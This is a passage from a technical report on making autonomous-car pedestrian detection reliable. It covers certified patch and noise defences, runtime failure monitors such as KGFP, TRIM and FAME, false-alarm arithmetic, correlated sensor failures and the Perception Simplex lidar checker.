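| Average precision on ordinary images (70.3% with no defence) | 69.6% | 69.3% |
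| Ordinary images that cause a false alert | 2.4% | none |
| Computing cost | about twice the detector's running time | 120 extra runs of the detector |

ObjectSeeker's figures also include a guarantee of the right class, which DetectorGuard doesn't offer. Both defences reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary images. But at 30 frames per second, a false alert rate of 2.4% would produce about 43 false alerts a minute, too many for a car to brake for each one. ObjectSeeker's processing time is easier to reduce, because its runs can take place in parallel. With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues processed an image from the smaller VOC dataset in 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames per second.

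The relevant figure for someone wearing a patch is 15.5%. It is low partly because Xiang and colleagues set the detector so that it finds only 60% of COCO's objects even without an attack, and partly because many of the objects are small. In a 640-by-480-pixel image, a square patch covering 1% of the area is about 55 pixels wide, wider than a pedestrian in a 40-by-100-pixel box. Pedestrians close to a car fill more of the image, so more of them might be certifiable, but a team would have to measure this on its own recordings.

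The certificate also counts an object as found if the box overlaps any part of it. A box around a pedestrian's foot would qualify, but a planner using that box might misjudge the pedestrian's size or position. When Xiang and colleagues required the box to cover more of the object, certified recall fell sharply for patches on the object itself.

A proof that covers 15.5% of objects can't support a requirement such as 1 miss in 100,000 encounters. These figures are from 2022, and no newer certified recall for hiding patches seems to have replaced them. Newer masking research mostly concerns image classifiers, which give one label to the whole image. *MRCert* (2026) describes how a masking defence can raise a warning if any masked copy of the image gets a different label from the original, or try to recover the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning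 Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee of a warning to images that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. Extending these results to detectors is difficult because, as *LipSSD* (2026) notes, a detector's output is not a single label.

### Bounding small changes with noise

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed a certificate for the other kind of attack, in which every pixel may change slightly. Their method, median smoothing, works with any detector and needs no retraining:

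1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. For each edge of a box, take the median position across the copies.

A small change to the original image barely alters the overall set of noisy copies, so it can't move the median far. The attacker's budget, ε, is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the pixel values. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the median after any attack within the budget lies between two percentiles of the positions measured without the attack:

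lower percentile = Φ(−ε ÷ σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is half of σ, the percentiles are the 31st and the 69th. If the left edge of a pedestrian's box is at pixel 200 at the 31st percentile and pixel 206 at the 69th, no attack within the budget can move the median outside that range. Calculating the same range for the other three edges gives a lower limit on how well the box still fits the pedestrian.

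More noise allows a larger budget but makes people harder to detect, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. If the detector misses a pedestrian in most of the noisy copies, there is no useful box to certify. The share of objects certified therefore depends on the budget and the noise level, and means little unless both are reported with it.

The method is also slow. A detector that handles 30 images per second would need 33 seconds for 1,000 noisy copies of one frame. The percentiles are estimated from these copies, so using fewer makes the range wider or less certain. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed as the main weakness of smoothing methods in general. Even a ranger's alert might come too late if many cameras shared one computer.

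### Tracing intervals through the network

Formal verification does not use random sampling. In interval propagation, the verifier gives each pixel a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, instead of a single value, then calculates a range for every number the network computes. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x − y lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for the position of each edge of the bounding box.

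*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) turns these ranges into a lower bound on IoU, the overlap between the detector's box and the true one. If the true box is 40 by 100 pixels and each edge of the detector's box is within 2 pixels of the true edge, the IoU is at least 0.86. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested the method on runway detection during landing and on handwritten digits.

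The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors add up from layer to layer until the verifier cannot rule out a missed detection that is actually impossible. More precise methods split the problem into many smaller cases, which takes much longer.

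Neural network verification is still far from covering a detector in a car, as an annual competition shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a task based on the YOLOv2 detector. The task's designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the image to 52 by 52 pixels, less than 1% of the pixels in a 640 by 480 frame. A tool passes a test if it proves that at least one raw box still detects the object after any allowed change to the image. The proof does not cover non-maximum suppression, the later step that merges boxes and sometimes deletes a correct one.

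The task returned in 2026, when 13 tools took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tools had 100 seconds per image for some classifiers of images only 32 pixels wide. Verification doesn't change the model, so it has no direct effect on accuracy, but models simple enough to verify can be inaccurate. One competing team supplied two image classifiers that it had made smaller so that tools could verify them, and these label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

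Ladner and colleagues also warn that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real processors round their results. A proof might therefore not hold on the car's hardware when a score is very close to the threshold. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

### Why a patch certificate doesn't cover fog, larger patches or backdoors

Every certificate depends on assumed limits on the attacker. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that certified defences need strict assumptions and apply only to a preset size and number of patches.

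*A larger patch* can leave too little of the object visible once the defence has covered the patch, as the four-cell patch did in the grid. ObjectSeeker runs the same way for any patch size, so it may still work, but evaluators have to repeat the proof for each size and again for two patches. On 200 VOC images, ObjectSeeker certified only 5.1% of objects against two patches of 0.5% each when the patches could be on the object. Defending against two patches also means trying pairs of covered areas, and 120 areas make over 7,000 pairs.

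Fog affects the whole image, so covering part of the image leaves the rest just as foggy. The patch certificate relies on the detector recognising a pedestrian from the uncovered part of a clear image. In fog, the detector may not recognise the pedestrian even with nothing covered.

Certificates for small pixel changes don't help with fog either. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 allows a change of about 0.001 to every value in a 640 by 480 colour image. A light haze that changed every value by 0.1 would need a budget of 96. A patch covering 1% of the image, with changes of 0.5, would need 48. Changes to a whole scene need their own certificate. *COMMIT* (2024), for example, gives a lower bound on IoU for systems that combine several sensors when the scene changes within a stated range.

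A backdoor can respond to a trigger that the certificate doesn't cover, such as a whole outfit or a particular combination of objects. If the trigger is no larger than the certified patch, masking also protects a certified pedestrian from it, because the proof holds whatever is printed on the patch. But a model with high certified recall can still contain a backdoor, so the buyer still has to check where the model came from and scan it.

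## Monitors that raise an alarm in use

Tests, model scans and patch certificates come before a detector enters service, and none of them rules out every miss. Monitors are meant to catch the remaining misses while the detector is in use. Pedestrians on a live road aren't labelled, so a monitor can't check the detector's object list against correct labels and has to infer misses from indirect signs.

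### What a monitor can look at

| Signal | What raises an alarm | A pedestrian it could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The detector's boxes have low scores | One with no box, and therefore no score |
| Unfamiliar input | The image differs from the training images | One half hidden by a parked car on an ordinary street |
| Internal features | The numbers inside the detector resemble those from past failures | One missed for a reason that caused none of the past failures |
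| Consistency | A tracked object vanishes, jumps or changes label | One whom the detector never found |
| Sensor health | The image is dark, blurred, dazzled or blocked | One missed in a clean image |

Confidence is the signal that needs the least extra computation, because the detector already produces it, but it can be worse than guessing at identifying frames with missed objects. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor that flagged a lidar frame when the detector's highest score was low. The monitor's AUC was 0.436, compared with 0.5 for guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to include at least one high score.

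Sensor-health checks, such as Tesla's degradation detector, look for causes of missed detections rather than the misses themselves. Related checks compare the vehicle's situation with its operational design domain, using, for example, its position or the brightness of the image. A team can often quantify the coverage of such a check. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a model approved only for Germany. If driving abroad accounts for half of all use outside the approved conditions, and a location check recognises 99% of that driving, the check covers 49.5% of all use outside those conditions.

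Aviation guidance also calls for several kinds of monitor. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European regulator EASA distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation.

### Why unfamiliarity and failure are different

Many published monitors try to flag images unlike the training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution*. Such monitors can raise needless alarms and also miss real failures. At a carnival, a car's monitor may raise an alarm because the training data contained no such costumes, even if the detector finds everyone. On an ordinary street, the detector may miss a woman half hidden by a van, and the monitor will raise no alarm because nothing in the image is unfamiliar.

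*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) warns that very good results at spotting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety. It argues that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by separating three kinds of monitor. One checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, another whether the image resembles the training data, and a third whether this particular model is likely to be wrong.

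Many methods don't even measure unfamiliarity well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, studied image classifiers, whose methods many detector monitors borrow. Some methods measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the model is about the label. Both may miss a dog shown to a model trained only to tell cars from trucks, because the model never needed features that set dogs apart and may confidently choose "truck". When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, a standard distance method detected them with an AUC of only 0.537.

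A team can measure how often an unfamiliarity monitor flags ordinary images, but it can't measure the monitor's coverage, the share of unfamiliar images it catches, because it can't collect a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. The 2022 work on assurance cases concludes that teams can establish a false-alarm rate for such monitors and rank them against one another, but can't establish an absolute detection rate.

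### Benchmarks that leave out ignored objects

Published scores for these monitors mostly come from one benchmark, introduced in 2022 with a method called VOS. Researchers run a detector on images that should contain only unfamiliar objects, so they count every box it returns as an error. They then measure how well the monitor distinguishes these boxes from those on ordinary images.

A monitor has nothing to score if the detector returns no box. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that a detector trained on street scenes returned no boxes for 59% of images in one part of the benchmark. A monitor could be rated excellent on that part even if the detector ignored every unfamiliar animal on the road. Montoya and colleagues propose also measuring how many unfamiliar objects the detector finds, ignores or mislabels as familiar ones.

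The benchmark can also make monitors look worse than they are. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that around 13% of the objects detected in the "unfamiliar" images belong to familiar classes, such as cars. The benchmark counts a correct box on one of these cars as an error and penalises a monitor for accepting it. Conversely, some of the ordinary images used to set the alarm threshold contain unfamiliar objects, such as camels. Flagging a box on a camel then counts as a false alarm, which pushes the threshold towards fewer alarms.

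Wu and colleagues retrain the detector to treat unfamiliar objects as background, which cut false detections on those objects by 91% for one YOLO model. This helps when the detector mistakes a harmless object for a car, but it needs care in a safety system because it may also hide real obstacles. If a camel is in the road, a wrongly labelled box might have made the car brake, but after retraining the planner may receive no box.

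### KGFP: comparing the detector with a general vision model

Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), which Zimmermann and colleagues released in March 2026, learns from the detector's own misses. It works as follows:

1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and KGFP copies its feature maps at three scales.
2. DINO, a general vision model that learned from unlabelled images, summarises the same image in 768 numbers.
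3. A trained network combines the detector's features with DINO's summary and reduces them to 64 numbers. Another reduces DINO's summary alone to 64 numbers.
4. KGFP treats the two lists as directions in space and measures the angle between them. It rejects the image if the angle is too large.

For training, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled an image as safe if YOLOv8 found everyone in it and unsafe if it missed anyone. KGFP learned to produce small angles for safe images and large ones for unsafe images. Two unrelated lists of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles, so the design should raise an alarm by default when neither model extracts anything meaningful from an image.

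The team set the threshold so that KGFP would reject 5% of the safe images. It then measured recall on the images that each monitor accepted, both on ordinary COCO photographs and on six shifted domains (cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather):

| Monitor | Recall on COCO | Average over six shifted domains | Recall in bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% | 66.1% |
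| Three methods based on unfamiliarity | 65.1% to 65.5% | 29.8% to 32.8% | 67.3% to 68.3% |
| DINO's features alone, with the same safe and unsafe labels | 69.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 34.2% | 71.4% |

On COCO, the unfamiliarity methods barely improved on having no monitor, since most misses occur in ordinary-looking photographs. Their AUC was between 0.52 and 0.54, against 0.929 for KGFP. Part of KGFP's advantage comes from training on labelled failures, which the unfamiliarity methods lacked. The angle matters little, because replacing it with an ordinary classification layer lowered recall on COCO by only 0.8 percentage points. The comparison doesn't include a monitor trained with the same labels on YOLOv8's features alone, so DINO's contribution is hard to isolate.

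KGFP raises recall by removing images with missed people from the count, not by finding those people. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report what share of all images it rejected, but their figures imply a minimum share of people in the rejected images. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all the people, and its recall in the accepted images was 84.5%. Even if every person it found was in an accepted image, those images contained at most 64.3 ÷ 84.5, or 76%, of all the people. The rejected images therefore contained at least 24%. By the same arithmetic, they contained at least 67% of the people YOLOv8 missed, so coverage was at least 67% before allowing for late alarms.

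The 5% false-alarm rate may not hold on the road. All 2,693 test images appear to contain people, while a car's camera also records many empty streets. KGFP's rejection rate on images of empty streets is unknown.

Results on shifted images were much weaker. KGFP had the highest average, but the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in the images that KGFP accepted. A good monitor would have rejected most of those images. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that KGFP reaches 85% recall on both ordinary images and novel domains, but their own figure for novel domains is 34.2%. Five of the domains are art or crafts, so the weather result is more relevant to cars. In bad weather, KGFP reduced the share of people missed from 33.9% to 28.6% in accepted images.

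Zimmermann and colleagues tested only natural failures, and they acknowledge that an attacker might fool both YOLOv8 and DINO at once. They leave running time for later work, although the monitor has to run a second large model on every image it checks.

### A monitor for lidar

Yatbaz and colleagues developed TRIM, which monitors a lidar detector called CenterPoint without needing a second vision model. For each channel of the detector's internal feature maps, TRIM computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then uses these statistics from several successive frames to estimate the probability of a miss.

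The test used 150 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. A frame counted as a failure if CenterPoint missed any road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car, which happened in about 15% of frames. TRIM's AUC was 0.704. The false-alarm rate depends on how many failures the team wants to catch:

| Share of failed frames caught | Share of good frames flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
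| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At 90%, only about 20% of alarms would be real, only slightly more than the 15% expected from flagging frames at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as supporting evidence for a larger system, not as a standalone alarm. Its network takes only 0.16 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor, excluding the time to extract the statistics.

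TRIM could also predict failures half a second ahead about as well as it could detect current ones. That might give a car more time to react, but some of this accuracy probably comes from misses that had already begun and continued.

The two tests used different sensors, scenes and definitions of a miss, so KGFP's far higher AUC doesn't prove it is the better method.

### FAME: rules about tracked objects

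A consistency monitor needs no training if engineers can write down what should never happen. A pedestrian ten metres ahead, for example, can't vanish between two frames. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework in which engineers write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measurements may change over time, and a program converts each rule into a monitor.

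A monitor checked YOLOv4 against one rule in the CARLA driving simulator. Once the detector has classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames until the object leaves the area. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time YOLOv4 needed.

In 100 ordinary scenarios, FAME raised no false alarms. In another 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, YOLOv4 failed in 31, and FAME caught 29 of those failures. In one case, glare made the detector miss a previously tracked pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. In another, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but it never lost the pedestrian completely.

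29 out of 31 is 93.5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 99%. For false alarms, Yang and Wang give an interval of 0 to 3.6% per scenario. If a scenario lasted one minute, 3.6% would mean about two false alarms an hour. They report no false-alarm rate for the 69 difficult scenarios in which the detector didn't fail, where false alarms are probably more likely.

Yang and Wang also counted the detector's failures using the same rule the monitor checks, so the result mainly shows that the monitor enforces its rule. It doesn't measure how many dangerous misses the rule leaves out, such as a pedestrian the detector never classified as one.

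In both uncaught failures, the detector relabelled a pedestrian with high confidence, for example as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and would close it with a rule that a true pedestrian must never have the label "statue". But the monitor can't check that rule in use, because the true labels aren't available then. It could check whether a tracked object changes from "pedestrian" to "statue", or whether a "statue" moves. A person who stands still and is mislabelled from the first frame would pass both checks, so catching that failure takes evidence from outside the detector.

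A rule that raises an alarm when an object's label keeps changing might have helped in Tempe. The software changed the woman's label for the second time 4.2 seconds before impact, and the car had to start braking by 2.1 seconds before impact, so an alarm at the second change would have come early enough. But this rule is proposed with hindsight, and a team would have to measure how often it fires on harmless objects before using it.

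### How many alarms are real

Misses are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 contains a miss, and a monitor has 90% coverage and flags 5% of good images. At 10 images a second, an hour of driving looks like this:

| | Images per hour | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a miss | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Without a miss | 35,964 | 1,798 | 34,166 |

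Only 32 of the 1,830 alarms (1.8%) are real. A car that slowed down for each alarm would do so every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, and there would still be 32 false alarms an hour.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the detector fails, so a monitor that looks useful on a difficult test set can be useless on a detector that rarely fails. If only 1 image in 100,000 contained a miss, the same monitor would raise over 5,000 false alarms for each real one.

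*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes separate measures for these three effects. *Safety gain* is the benefit from using the monitor, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the harm to the system's normal performance. In the example, they correspond to the 32 misses flagged, the 4 misses not flagged and the 1,798 good images flagged. A team can also weight each outcome, so that missing a pedestrian in the car's path counts more than missing one on the far pavement.

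### What combining frames gains and costs

A monitor can wait for several flagged images before it raises an alarm. If its errors were independent from image to image, this would solve most of the problem:

| Rule | Misses caught, if they last long enough | False alarms per hour | Wait after the first image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged image | 90% | 1,798 | none |
| Three flagged in a row | 73% | 4.5 | 0.2 seconds |
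| At least four of five flagged | 92% | 1.1 | 0.4 seconds |

The four-of-five rule catches slightly more misses than checking a single image and almost eliminates false alarms. At 50 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds the rule takes. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on the car's braking distance.

In practice, a monitor's errors tend to repeat from one image to the next, as the detector's misses do. If the monitor still flags 5% of good images, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, the false alarms come in about 180 runs an hour, averaging ten images each. Requiring flags on four out of five images removes only the shortest runs and leaves about 130 false alarms an hour instead of 1.1. Coverage may not improve either, since a monitor that fails to flag a miss in one image will probably fail in the next four.

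Lidar measurements support the pessimistic view that extra frames reduce false alarms only slightly. When Yatbaz and colleagues gave TRIM four frames spanning 1.5 seconds instead of one, the false-alarm rate at 95% coverage fell only from 81.8% to 75.9%. In a version that used more of the detector's layers, eight frames spanning 3.5 seconds lowered the rate from 82.6% to 77.4%. Frames further apart would probably differ more, but collecting them would take longer than a car can wait.

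A sequential test does not require the number of images to be fixed in advance. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies one to trackers. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each image, it multiplies the score by how many times more likely the result is during a failure than during normal operation. With the rates in the example, a flagged image multiplies the score by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and an unflagged one by 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which takes more images if the evidence is weaker. With a threshold of 1,000, two flagged images bring the score to 324, and a third brings it to 5,832 and raises the alarm.

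As long as nothing is wrong, the probability that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. This guarantee fails if one false alarm makes the next more likely and the multipliers don't allow for it. Unflagged images push the score towards zero, so a monitor that runs for hours has to reset it regularly, and each reset creates another chance of a false alarm. In tests on four video datasets, the method controlled false alarms and detected failures after short delays, but when tracking gets worse gradually, it can detect the problem late or not at all.

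### Testing for failures that the monitor shares with the detector

The rate of silent failures is the detector's miss rate multiplied by 1 − coverage. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows that it is unsafe to measure coverage once and reuse it for every new version of the detector, because coverage depends on which failures the monitored component produces, and retraining changes those failures.

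In an invented example, a monitor catches 90% of misses caused by glare but only 10% of those caused by dark clothing. Retraining makes the detector much better in glare and slightly worse with dark clothing:

| Per million encounters | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Misses from glare | 80 | 10 |
| Misses from dark clothing | 20 | 30 |
| All misses | 100 | 40 |
| Misses the monitor catches | 74 | 12 |
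| Coverage | 74% | 30% |
| Silent misses | 26 | 28 |

The new detector misses fewer than half as many people as the old one, but the number of silent misses rises slightly. If the team had reused the old coverage of 74%, it would have expected about 10 silent misses.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used lidar to trigger emergency braking. They let each version of the network drive without the monitor and recorded everything up to the crash. They then replayed the same drive with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. They found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective, even though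 the monitor had its own sensor.

A team can adapt this method to an object detector:

1. Run the detector alone on labelled encounters and collect its misses and relabellings.
2. Replay the same recordings with the monitor, and count an alarm only if it comes before the deadline for that encounter.
3. Calculate coverage separately for each cause, such as glare, darkness, crowding or an adversarial patch.
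4. Make the images gradually darker or foggier. If the detector's recall falls but the alarm rate doesn't rise, the two share a blind spot.
5. Repeat all of this after every retraining, even if nobody has changed the monitor.

Auditors should check step 3 most carefully for monitors that use the detector's own features or the same camera image. A person who appears too dark to see leaves little information in either, and a monitor trained only on natural misses has not been trained on the features that a backdoor or patch produces.

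Collecting enough misses is difficult when the detector is good. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, a monitor has to catch all of 29 independent misses. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 encounters would need about 290,000 encounters to produce 29 misses, and the same again for each cause of misses. Most teams will have to provoke misses with staged scenes, altered images or patches. Deleting boxes from the object list is quicker, but if testers delete them only after tracking has begun, they test only for pedestrians who vanish. They also need cases in which the pedestrian is missing from the list from the first frame.

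## Independent channels and the response to an alarm

A monitor that uses the same camera image as the detector can miss the same objects, so catching some misses requires evidence from another source. The car also needs to respond usefully to the alarm, sometimes within a second or two.

### Fusing, voting and checking

Fusion combines data from several sensors, usually cameras, lidar and radar, into one object list. On KITTI street scenes, camera and lidar detectors often detected objects that the other missed, according to *VaLID* (2024), although the lidar detectors also produced many false detections. The racing car in *HALO* (2025) runs three detectors in parallel: a neural lidar detector, a radar detector and a simple program that groups lidar points. The radar can detect vehicles too far away to appear in the lidar data.

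In a voting design, several detectors examine the same scene and a rule decides which objects to keep. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe three such rules. Suppose three detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, each wrongly report one at a given spot 1% of the time, and make their errors independently:

| Rule | Keeps an object if | Pedestrians missed | False pedestrian at that spot |
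|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | any detector reports it | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% |
| Consensus | at least half report it | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Unanimous | all three report it | 3% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Three detectors under the unanimous rule miss three times as many pedestrians as one detector alone. No voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses. In Nagao and Machida's example, two detectors process a scene with a person, a bike and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog, so no voting rule can list all three.

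A checker is a simpler program that looks for one kind of dangerous error and can overrule the complex detector. Because it doesn't have to drive the car, engineers can choose an algorithm they can analyse completely.

### One in a million or one in 10,000

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or once in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's misses come from a common cause, such as heavy rain, that defeats both at once:

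both miss = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

That is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse. The common cause accounts for 99% of the joint misses, so neither improving each channel in dry weather nor adding a third channel that fails in the same rain would change the result much.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give a general version. If each channel fails with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both fail with a probability of about ρ*p* + *p*². They measured ρ for pairs of small image classifiers. The last column below applies their formula to channels that each fail 1 time in 1,000:

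| Pair of networks | Correlation of errors | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | 0.71 to 0.74 | about 1 in 1,400 |
| Separate training data | 0.57 to 0.66 | 1 in 1,500 to 1,750 |
| Different views of a 3D digit | about 0.25 | about 1 in 4,000 |

Changing the network's architecture made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors. Training the networks to make different errors brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. The correlation was highest on the eighth of images where both networks were most confident, and there it was close to 1 even with separate training data. Disagreement between two networks is therefore a poor alarm for confident errors.

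These networks labelled letters, digits and tiny photographs, and were wrong far more often than 1 time in 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Still, the figures show that a team can't assume two models are independent just because it trained them separately.

To claim a joint miss rate of 1 in a million from two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000, the team has to show that the channels are nearly independent, with ρ no larger than about 0.001. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly, which here means about 3 million independent cases.

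### What can defeat several sensors at once

Different sensors fail differently in some conditions. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software and calibration faults can undermine the whole combination of sensors. A frozen frame or a delay corrupts the data before it is fused. If a knock shifts a sensor on its mounting, the objects it detects appear in the wrong place, although the sensor still seems to work normally.

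Headlights are another possible common cause. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) note that a strong light such as a high beam can overwhelm a lidar's receiver, and the same light can dazzle a camera. Their method runs Baidu's Apollo driving software with and without simulated sensor faults, so they can attribute a safety violation to the fault. They reproduced more than 60% of the violations with a real vehicle.

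The second channel may also be too weak to help much. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that radar missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians in the training data of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. If its misses were independent of the camera's, the radar would catch only 22% of the pedestrians the camera missed. *TransCAR* attributes the misses mainly to the radar's narrow vertical view and coarse resolution, and suggests that mounting it on the roof might help.

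An attacker can deliberately look for a common cause of failure. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes 3D-printed objects shaped to avoid detection by both sensors. The team tested the lidar on a real road, but it lost access to its test vehicle and so tested both sensors together only at miniature scale. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work in which altered shapes made a driving system miss objects and crash. These experiments show that camera and lidar can't be treated as independent against an attacker, but not how reliably such an object would work against a car in traffic.

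### Perception Simplex, step by step

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, add a lidar checker to ordinary driving software. The checker uses no neural network. It works as follows:

1. The lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams in each direction. The program assumes that the lowest beam hits the road.
2. It draws a line from each point to the one above and measures the slope. On a flat road the slope is about 0°, and on an upright surface it is 90°.
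3. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, it marks an obstacle.
4. It compares each obstacle with the driving software's object list. If the list covers the obstacle, the checker does nothing.
5. If the list doesn't cover it, the checker works out whether the obstacle and the car could meet before the car can stop. If they could, it brakes.

An upright obstacle that two beams hit can't pass as road. If the slope from the road to the first point on the obstacle is *s*, and the slope between the two points is 90°, then the slope changes first by *s* and then by 90° − *s*. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the 10° threshold. An obstacle that only one beam hits needs a separate check on the slope.

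Beams spread out with distance, so a low obstacle has to be closer before two of them hit it. The distance at which the checker is certain to find an obstacle of a given height then limits the car's speed:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, for an obstacle 0.75 metres high, braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. At that speed, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. Below that speed, it should never hit a stationary obstacle of that height merely because the driving software missed it.

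The assumed delay looks too short. In the study's own timings, the checker's two parts together took up to 48 milliseconds, and real brakes also need time to build up pressure. A total delay of 0.3 seconds would lower the limit to about 56 km/h.

The guarantee rests on several other assumptions:

- *Every beam returns from the first solid thing it meets.* Rain, fog, dust and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent this. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. A range of 100 metres would shrink to 10 in haze, which lowers the speed limit to about 44 km/h.
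- *At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle.* Very close obstacles therefore need extra sensors lower down.
- *The obstacle is stationary or moving away.* The guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs into the road, although braking would still reduce the impact.
- *Someone has set a minimum height.* A person lying in the road is much lower than 0.75 metres, so protecting them takes a lower speed or a denser lidar.

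The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from road, not the later steps that group points and filter out noise.

### Why the checker needs no label

To avoid a collision, the car has to stay out of every occupied area, whether a pedestrian, a van or a fallen tree occupies it. Bansal and colleagues show that the mathematical condition for reaching a destination safely depends only on all the occupied areas combined. For each obstacle, the checker therefore needs only the distance to it, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

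Labels still help to predict where something will move, so leaving them out limits what the checker can catch. In Tempe, the software had the woman on its list but kept changing her label and predicting the wrong path. Perception Simplex protects against missed obstacles but not against changing labels. Because it checks only whether the list covers each obstacle, it might not have intervened.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison showed that the program had found 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had found those as well. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to the program splitting one vehicle into two boxes. Zero misses is a good result, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases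 themselves, and many of the labels show the same object in successive frames.

In a simulator, they also removed obstacles from the driving software's list. Below 64 km/h, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, but there were more collisions at higher speeds. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies a similar lidar check to air taxis, which must confirm that their landing spot is clear.

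### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

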